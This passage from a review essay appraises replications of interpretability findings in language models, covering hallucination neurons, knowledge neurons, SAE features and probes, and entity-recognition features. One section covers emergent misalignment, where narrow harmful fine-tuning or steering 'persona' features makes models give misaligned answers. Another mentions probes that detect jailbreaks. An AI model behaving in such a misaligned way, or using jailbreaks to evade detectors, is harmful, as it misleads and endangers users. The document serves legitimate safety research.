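| General | trivia | free text | 0.861 |
| Law | identify what a court held | five options | 0.796 |
| Finance | classify the sentiment of a phrase | three options | 0.811 |
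| Science | school science questions | four options | 0.802 |
| Morality | judge an action | two options | 0.846 |
| Code | spot a vulnerability | two options | 0.585 |

"Hallucination" here means any wrong answer, including a misjudged sentiment, which is some distance from inventing a fact.

Transfer was best between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both involve structured reasoning, but law and science are also the two datasets of multiple-choice questions with four or five options. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check, because all four of its datasets are medical. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes transferred between two sets of exam questions with AUROCs of 0.762 and 0.821. Probes trained on PubMedQA, which asks yes-or-no style questions about research abstracts, scored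 only 0.54 to 0.59 on the exams, so transfer can fail within one subject when the task changes.

Some probes did much worse than guessing on a new domain. In Nemotron-4B, the code probe had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that the same neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another. A model's bias towards one answer could produce the same reversal. Suppose "yes" is correct for half of 100 questions, and the model answers "yes" to 70, including all 50 where "yes" is correct. A probe that only detects the word "yes" would predict errors with an AUROC of 0.69. On a dataset where the model answered "no" too often by the same amount, the same probe would score 0.31. This bias could also inflate the scores within two-option domains.

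Their activation measure also differs. They call it CETT but leave out the division by the layer's total output, so a neuron's value can rise just because the whole layer is more active. The omission probably affects which neurons the probe picks more than how well it detects errors. When Vankadaru and colleagues compared CETT with a simpler activation measure, the best AUROCs differed by at most about 0.005, but the two lists of top 100 neurons had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.03 to 0.05.

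Individual cells of the transfer matrix are unreliable because each is based on 26 to 264 test examples. For Llama-3.1-8B on financial text, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.890 in one table and 0.662 in another. The averages over five models are more reliable, and the overall gap is too large to be noise.

Failed transfer doesn't show that the domains use different neurons, because two probes could rely on the same neurons with different weights. The Jaccard similarity of 0.467 between seeds doesn't settle this, since every comparison was within one domain. The results better support the practical warning against using a trivia-trained probe as a general error detector, since these probes averaged between 0.51 and 0.63 on the other five tasks.

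### Five diagnostics on factual questions

Cavus and colleagues stayed closer to the original study in their re-test of September 2026. They used its CETT measure and three of its question sets, with Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma 4B. But they counted refusals as wrong answers, fixed the penalty in advance, and kept neurons with negative as well as positive weights. Their probes kept between two and ten neurons. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the main run kept nine, and a repeat run that they used for most of their diagnostics kept ten.

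For Gemma, the AUROCs were 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. They say the first two exceed the original results, but the two sets of results measure different quantities. Their "gap" is AUROC minus 0.5, while the original gap is the accuracy of the H-Neuron probe minus that of a random-neuron probe. An AUROC of 0.811 typically corresponds to an accuracy of about 73%, so even if the baseline is guessing, the gap in accuracy is about 0.23, not 0.31. They also describe the original figures as coming from a different model family, though they match the original results for Gemma-3-4B.

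A closer comparison uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false responses, for probes trained on TriviaQA. Cavus and colleagues got 71% on TriviaQA (77% in the original), 78% on BioASQ (originally 71%) and 65% on NQ-Open (originally 71%). Detection replicated but was not clearly better than in the original. The very high AUROC within BioASQ might partly reflect refusals, which are easier to recognise than false answers.

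They propose five diagnostics as a minimum standard for anyone who claims to have localised a behaviour in a few neurons. Three of them examine a single selection, and all three raised a warning on every question set:

| Diagnostic | Warning level | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons that correlate above 0.7 with an unselected one | over 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
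| Average Jaccard similarity between bootstrap resamples | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also rank at the top of an L2 probe | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Nineteen of the 22 neurons have close correlates, as one would expect from an L1 probe. But a correlation of 0.7 means that two neurons share only about half their variance, so some of the correlates may be poor substitutes. A more direct test would be to remove the selected neurons, retrain the probe on the rest, and measure how much accuracy it loses.

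The L2 comparison is less informative than it looks. An L2 probe spreads its weight over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so its few highest-weighted neurons can change easily. The overlaps of 10%, 25% and 0% are also based on small counts (one neuron in ten, two in eight and none in four). Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that their warning levels are rules of thumb.

Another diagnostic checks whether the same neurons are selected for different questions and models. In Gemma, TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Two random sets drawn from the 348,160 neurons would be very unlikely to share four ($p = 2.4 \times 10^{-17}$). But random sets are a weak baseline, because an L1 probe may tend to select neurons with large and variable activations whatever the label. Overlap with neurons selected for an unrelated label would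 be a fairer comparison.

Although the lists of neurons differed, all six transfers between question sets beat guessing, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868. The probe trained on TriviaQA did better on BioASQ than on TriviaQA itself. The NQ-Open and BioASQ probes had no neurons in common, but the one trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, and the one trained on BioASQ had 0.646 on NQ-Open. This pair is the clearest case for separating detection from localisation, because information about false answers must be available from more than one set of neurons. Both probes would still need their decision thresholds adjusted, since their balanced accuracies on the new questions were only 50–54%.

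### What happens when the neurons are switched off

The remaining diagnostic compares switching off the selected neurons with switching off random neurons from the same layers. On TriviaQA, switching off Gemma's nine selected neurons lowered its accuracy from 0.496 to 0.472, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 0.482. Cavus and colleagues conclude that this confirms the original causal claim and that the effect exceeds the random baseline.

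Their significance test doesn't support the second part. It compares suppression with the unmodified model (p < 0.001). They report no test of the difference between selected and random neurons, which is one percentage point, or five questions in 500. The p-value may also be too small. For MedGemma they report $p = 0.026$ for a drop of 0.9 points, which is four or five answers in 500, but an exact test on so few changed answers can't give a p-value below about 0.06. They probably pooled their five random seeds, and if those runs reused the same questions, the answers were not independent.

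Suppressing these neurons lowered accuracy, which also fits poorly with the original claim. If they push a model towards false answers, suppressing them should leave accuracy unchanged or raise it. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 0.490. Both drops might occur if any disturbance to the model does a little damage. These results don't conclusively refute the claim, because the selection could include neurons with negative weights, which are more active on correct answers, and because the original scaling tests measured compliance instead of accuracy.

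Several other studies included random neurons. These are the changes they found, in percentage points, alongside those from Cavus and colleagues:

| Study | Outcome | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, Gemma 3 4B | follows misleading text, per unit of scaling | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi, three models | hallucination rate, neurons off | +0.2 | about 0 |
| Cavus and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA accuracy, neurons off | −2.4 | −1.4 |
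| Cavus and colleagues, MedGemma 4B | BioASQ accuracy, neurons off | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | correct titles in citations, neurons off | +6.5 | −16.4 |

Nguyen's replication compares the H-Neurons with random sets of 38 neurons, a control that the original scaling experiments lacked. Scaling the H-Neurons increased how often Gemma followed misleading text by 2.09 points per unit of scaling, while the random sets averaged 0.02 points, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.16. A better control would match the random neurons for activity, but this is still the best evidence that the selected neurons have a specific effect. The effect is narrow, because 862 of the 1,000 questions got the same result at every scaling factor.

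That replication also shows how scoring can distort such results. Under a different prompt, strong amplification made the model write out the text of its answer instead of the option's letter. The scoring program couldn't parse 150 answers, up from 9, so compliance appeared to fall. Nguyen also found that the apparent effect on harmful instructions depended on how much of each response the judge was given.

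Only Chen and colleagues found that suppression made answers more accurate. Suppressing the neurons they had linked to title errors improved accuracy on titles by about six points, and suppressing those linked to author errors did about the same for authors. But the test used only about 100 references, and accuracy on years and venues fell when they suppressed the neurons for those fields. Suppression beat random ablation in four of five fields, with a p-value of 0.062. Most of the advantage on titles comes from a large drop in accuracy under random ablation, which is odd because random ablation removed at most 224 of 1.77 million neurons.

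Vankadaru and colleagues compared the effects of intervening on selected and random neurons. Their measure of the model's output changed by 0.012 for selected neurons and 0.008 for random ones, a difference of 0.0042 (interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). The selected neurons may have a small advantage, but one larger than about 0.01 is unlikely. Stronger steering did not reliably make answers more or less correct.

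### Scoring the original claim

The claim that H-Neurons predict false answers on new prompts holds up for short factual questions. The two re-tests agree more than their conclusions suggest, because they varied different things. Cavus and colleagues tested transfer between sets of factual questions and found it useful, as the original study had. Vaddi and Vaddi tested transfer from trivia to tasks such as classifying sentiment and found almost none. Neither re-test isolates the effect of changing the subject. A team could measure it by writing legal, scientific and general questions in both free-text and multiple-choice form, then transferring probes between sets that differ only in subject or only in format.

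The evidence goes against the claim that the information sits in these neurons specifically. Even with the same model and question set, which neurons are selected depends heavily on the procedure. Gemma 3 4B had 38 H-Neurons on TriviaQA in one replication and nine in the other, with AUROCs of 0.843 and 0.811. *Neuron 4288*, an appendix to the replication by Nguyen, shows that the penalty also matters by following the neuron with the largest weight in the 38-neuron probe. That neuron was not selected under a stronger penalty and fell to fifth place among 219 neurons under a weaker one. On its own it had an AUROC of only 0.590, and removing it lowered the probe's accuracy by about one point.

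Random neurons can also match selected ones when the sets are large enough. Vankadaru and colleagues found that selected neurons had a clear lead only in sets smaller than about 50, and that the lead had disappeared by about 300. Part of this may come from pooling four datasets with very different error rates. PMC-LLaMA, for example, had an error rate of 75% on one dataset and 7% on another. For that model, a classifier given only each question's dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.76, almost as high as the probe's 0.767, and a few hundred random neurons can probably identify the dataset. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is more convincing, because the dataset alone would give an AUROC of about 0.67, while 500 random neurons reached 0.859 and selected neurons 0.863.

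Nobody has properly tested whether H-Neurons respond to falsehood itself. The original training set contrasts questions that the model always gets right with questions that it always gets wrong, and the second group probably contains more obscure people and places. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names could therefore do well on all three sets of real questions. A team could check this by taking questions that the model gets right only some of the time and comparing its right and wrong answers to the same question. The original study excluded those questions from training to get a cleaner signal.

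Support for the intervention claim depends on which outcome is measured. In Gemma 3 4B, scaling the selected neurons changes how often the model follows misleading text, and scaling random neurons doesn't have that effect. On factual questions, neither re-test found that suppressing the selected neurons made the model hallucinate less. A developer could reasonably use these neurons as one input to an error detector for short factual answers, but there is no good evidence that switching them off makes those answers more accurate.

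## What other re-tests of feature claims found

Before the work on hallucination neurons, Dai and colleagues (2022) reported that a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" depends on just two to five MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. When they set those neurons to zero, the model became less likely to give the right answer, while other predictions barely changed. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-tested the claim by applying the same method to grammar, where there is no fact to store.

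### Knowledge neurons

The method scores a neuron with activation $\bar{w}$ by

$$\alpha = \bar{w}\int_0^1 P'(\gamma\bar{w})\,d\gamma$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is set to $w$. This integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the drop in probability from zeroing the neuron. The suppression test therefore measures almost the same thing as the selection score, so it would be circular on the prompts used for selection.

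The selection procedure also partly determines the number of neurons. Niu and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum on at least 70% of the prompts, then adjusted the 70% threshold in steps of five percentage points until two to five neurons were left. A short list is therefore no evidence that the model stores a fact in so few neurons.

The method found two neurons in BERT for the choice between words like "this" and "these", one for singular and one for plural. It identified the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and the singular neuron for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". Chance could not produce such regular results. Suppressing the plural neuron also affected words the search had not included, such as "both" and "several".

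However, suppressing the neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that often precedes plural nouns but isn't grammatically plural. The neuron may therefore track which words occur together. Suppressing it changed the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues (2023), who found that editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

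Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. Finding grammar neurons doesn't prove this on its own, because a model could store facts and grammar in the same layers. The small effect of editing is better evidence against the idea that a few neurons hold a fact.

### Coffee features in Llama

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, re-tested the claims by Templeton and colleagues that SAEs produce interpretable features and that these features can steer a model. They had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet, so they used Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. They looked for a feature with a clear meaning and chose one in layer 18 whose automated description was "mentions of coffee and related terms".

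The coffee feature behaved as described. It fired on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose across four groups of sentences that were increasingly about coffee. Amplifying the feature changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

Other features did worse. One in layer 29, described as "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff" and fired on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, supposedly about climate change, was active on nearly 97% of tokens.

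Layer 18 had five coffee features with different descriptions. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to fit each description and found that they could not tell the features apart by their responses to these terms. Their table is slightly more favourable, since the matching feature responded most strongly for two of the five sets of terms, and chance would give one.

Steering also gave erratic results. Amplifying a tennis feature by a coefficient of 1 changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a coefficient of 2 changed it to tennis. But the examples show one sampled continuation per setting, and a slight change in probabilities can change which word the model samples. The switch to soccer may therefore be chance, and so may the successful examples. Sampling dozens of continuations per setting would settle this with little compute.

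Ronge and colleagues say their examples are not a representative sample, so their work shows that misleading descriptions are easy to find but not how common they are. The errors may also come from the language model that wrote the descriptions, since a feature for "coff" could be useful under an accurate name.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that a classifier trained on SAE features slightly outperformed one trained on the model's activations at detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for a similar advantage on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, then checked whether including SAE probes among the candidate methods improved the test score.

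An SAE probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, so they also tried small training sets, unequal classes and wrong labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement under any of these conditions.

They then looked for the reason the earlier result had not replicated. Probes that read only the last token did better with SAE features on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probe could use each feature's maximum over the whole prompt, as in the Anthropic study, it beat the last-token baseline on 19.6%. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the ordinary probe access to the whole prompt too, by training it to weight the tokens:

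$$\mathrm{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\cdot(x_t \cdot v)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, the learned vector $q$ determines the weight of each token, and $v$ is used for classification. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The three percentages match one, nine and four wins in 46 datasets, so the drop may involve only five datasets. Still, more than half of the apparent advantage came from giving only the SAE side access to the whole prompt.

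The study also shows that a feature can pass a held-out test and then fail on translated text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a test AUROC of 0.99. On sentences translated into French, its AUROC was 0.64, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They then tested the probes on other datasets with new jailbreaks, which are additions to harmful requests meant to make a model comply. They expected a probe on a few SAE features to generalise better because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Selecting features by difference in means and selecting them with an L1 penalty gave similar results.

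An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the new data. Probes on a small number of SAE features did nearly as well on the training and validation sets but worse on the new data. Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. Because the ordinary probe was almost perfect, the SAE probes had almost no room to beat it on this task, but that does not explain why they did worse.

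This is partly because the SAE discards information. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations lost only 0.002 AUROC on familiar test data, but 0.048 on the new data. Better feature selection could not recover information missing from the reconstruction.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data before the final comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too.

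The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that these experiments don't test whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even with a perfect SAE, he argued, a classifier restricted to a few concepts might not generalise better than one that uses everything. He thought a fairer test would have people choose which features the classifier may use, based on their understanding of them. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a useful SAE should capture concepts like harmful intent, and that a large gap suggests the SAE had not found the right concepts. Marks is right that the result doesn't establish how good the decomposition is, but it does count against using sparse SAE probes for this job.

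SAEs have also come close to a strong baseline. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) studied GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Khera also used. For each name, they computed a direction by averaging the activations over prompts with that name and subtracting the overall average. Editing the names in the model's activations worked about as well with some SAEs trained on the task's prompts as with these supervised directions.

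### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that steering a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o controlled this behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for similar features in four open-weight models.

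The team trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice and another on good advice in the same field, so that comparing the two would cancel out changes due to the subject alone. They ranked features by the difference in average activation between the two copies and took the 200 with the largest increases in each field. Most had no apparent connection to misalignment, so they read the features' descriptions and picked candidates whose descriptions mentioned things like jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery.

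Of 126 selected features, 25 induced misalignment when the researchers added them to a well-behaved model:

| Model | Features tested | Induced misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 25% |

The highest rates are somewhat inflated because the team used the same eight questions to choose the best feature and steering strength and to measure the rates. But the well-behaved copies of Gemma 3 27B gave no misaligned answers without steering, so chance cannot explain a rate of 62%.

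Vetter and colleagues also used a better baseline than most, steering with 50 random features per model from the same lists of 200. In the three smaller models, the random features averaged at most 0.2% misaligned answers at their best strength, while the selected features averaged between 2.2% and 4.6%. The comparison slightly favored the selected features because the team tried extra strengths for promising ones. It also has no random-feature figures for Gemma 3, the model with the strongest result.

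A feature's rank by change in activation did not predict how well it steered the model. Comparing the models therefore produced candidates, and most of the useful selection came from reading the feature descriptions.

Three of the four successful Llama features had already appeared in work by Arditi and Chen (2025), who selected features differently. This overlap is good evidence that the choice of features doesn't depend on one selection method. But both teams used the same SAEs, so it doesn't show that the features would reappear if the SAEs were retrained.

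Work without SAEs points to the same conclusion. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a finding that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction. It also discusses a critique by Rao and colleagues (2026), who argue that emergent misalignment and its repair are less robust than reported. It replies that the flaw they identified, a difference in answer length, affects the repair but not the misalignment.

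### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, reported SAE features that register whether Gemma 2 recognises a name. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. For players, films, cities and songs, they measured how often each feature fired on the last token of known and unknown names. They chose the unknown-entity feature by

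$$\arg\max_j\ \min_t\ \left(f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}\right)$$

where $f_{j,t}$ is the share of names of type $t$ on which feature $j$ fires. Judging each feature by its worst type is a good defence against luck. If a null feature has a 1% chance of passing for one type and the types are independent, its chance of passing for all four is one in 100 million.

Ferrando and colleagues then asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Amplifying the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer almost all of them. Amplifying the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, so the evidence that this feature makes the model invent answers is weaker. The effects were similar but less pronounced in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

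Other researchers have used different methods to confirm that models carry a signal for whether they recognize a name. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) trained ordinary probes to predict whether a name had occurred in a model's training data. The probes' AUROC exceeded 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) separated familiar from invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians in four models tested in Polish. Neither result is specific evidence for the features that Ferrando and colleagues chose, since many directions could carry the same information.

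*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025), which used the same separation scores, found that some of its sentence templates created spurious correlations. Because of this risk, the Bielik study reran its tests on cities and writers with one neutral template.

Steering shows that a direction can cause refusals, but not that the model normally relies on it. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) treats these as separate questions in an audit of the two Gemma 2 features. It also audits 147 subject-verb agreement features from another study, with new nouns because the published test set repeats the vocabulary researchers used to label the features.

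*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found seven features that were more active when a model declined a question than when it answered wrongly. Only one of them produced the opening word that carried the causal effect. That feature ranked fourth at separating the two kinds of response, so a researcher who kept only the top-ranked feature would have missed it.

### Why the claims failed

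The table groups these results by type of claim, and includes the re-tests of hallucination neurons and reasoning features:

| Type of claim | Claim | Re-test | Outcome | Main reason for any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | SAE probes beat ordinary probes | Kantamneni and colleagues | ahead on 8.7% of datasets when both read the whole prompt | weak baseline |
| Prediction | sparse SAE probes generalise better | Smith and colleagues | worse than ordinary probes on new data | partly information the SAE discards |
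| Prediction | activations register familiar names | *Toward a Gricean Retreat* | AUROC above 0.9 in larger models | none |
| Prediction | hallucination neurons predict false answers | Cavus and colleagues; Vaddi and Vaddi | works for short factual questions, poorly across tasks | change of task |
| Location | a few neurons hold a fact | Niu and colleagues | the same method finds grammar neurons | the selection rule sets the number |
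| Location | hallucination is tied to specific neurons | Cavus and colleagues | the list changes between resamples | correlated neurons and selection noise |
| Meaning | features match their descriptions | Ronge and colleagues | some do, but one coffee feature fires on "coffin" | description fits only some examples |
| Meaning | a contrast finds reasoning features | Ma and colleagues | none of 248 passed | confounding words |
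| Behavioural effect | editing knowledge neurons changes answers | Niu and colleagues | at most 5.2% of grammatical choices changed | effect too small |
| Behavioural effect | persona features control misalignment | Vetter and colleagues | 25 of 126 features induced it | none for those 25 |

Selection noise explains few of these failures. The "living room" feature and the harmful-intent probes did very well on held-out data of the same kind, but failed when the language or the source changed. Noise matters more for claims about where something is located in a model, as the changing lists of hallucination neurons showed. It would probably matter more in small studies without held-out data too, but these re-tests mostly concern larger studies.

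The problems revealed by a better baseline and by a test for confounds need different repairs. Giving the ordinary probe access to the whole prompt changed how SAE features compared with it, but not what any feature detects. No baseline would have helped with the features that respond to "coff" or to reasoning words, because the problem is the name researchers gave them.

The risk from unstable dictionaries is hard to assess because none of the re-tests of named features retrained the SAE. The risk is greatest when researchers rank features by the effect of ablating them. In the models that Delisle and Tan studied, the unstable features that share the dominant direction make up about 1% of active features but account for 2 to 66 times as large a share of total ablation importance.

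### How the record was selected

Researchers tend to re-test famous claims that they can study with public models. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can repeat the original experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4o, so outsiders look for similar features in other models. If they find none, the difference between models may be the reason, and even a successful search confirms only the general claim, not the original feature.

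In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two studies in which SAEs failed to help on a practical task. A year later, Korznikov and colleagues wrote of a growing number of negative results. SAEs had not become worse in the meantime, so the earlier shortage was probably due to what people tried and chose to publish.

Selective publication can make an occasional advantage look general. Suppose ten teams each compare SAE probes with a weak baseline on one dataset, and SAEs win on 19.6% of datasets. The chance that at least one team finds an advantage is 89%. If only the teams that find an advantage publish, readers will see one or two successes and no failures.

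Once a method is popular, a failed re-test can attract more attention than a successful one because it is surprising. In the discussion where Marks commented, a moderator promoted the DeepMind report partly because it reported negative results. A confirmation is harder to publish on its own. Vetter and colleagues confirmed the persona features as the first step of a study about where in the training data such features come from.

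The results are also not fully independent. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote the entity-recognition study, the 113-dataset comparison and the DeepMind report, and Nanda also co-wrote the GPT-2 study. All but the GPT-2 study used Gemma Scope SAEs, so they could share a flaw specific to that collection.

In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall that they had wanted SAEs to outperform other methods, but that promising results repeatedly disappeared when they found a stronger baseline. This makes their negative result more credible, and shared authorship doesn't mean that these researchers were biased against SAEs.

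The share of failures in the table is therefore not an estimate of how often published feature claims are wrong. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to draw claims at random from the literature, choose the test for each in advance, and publish every result.
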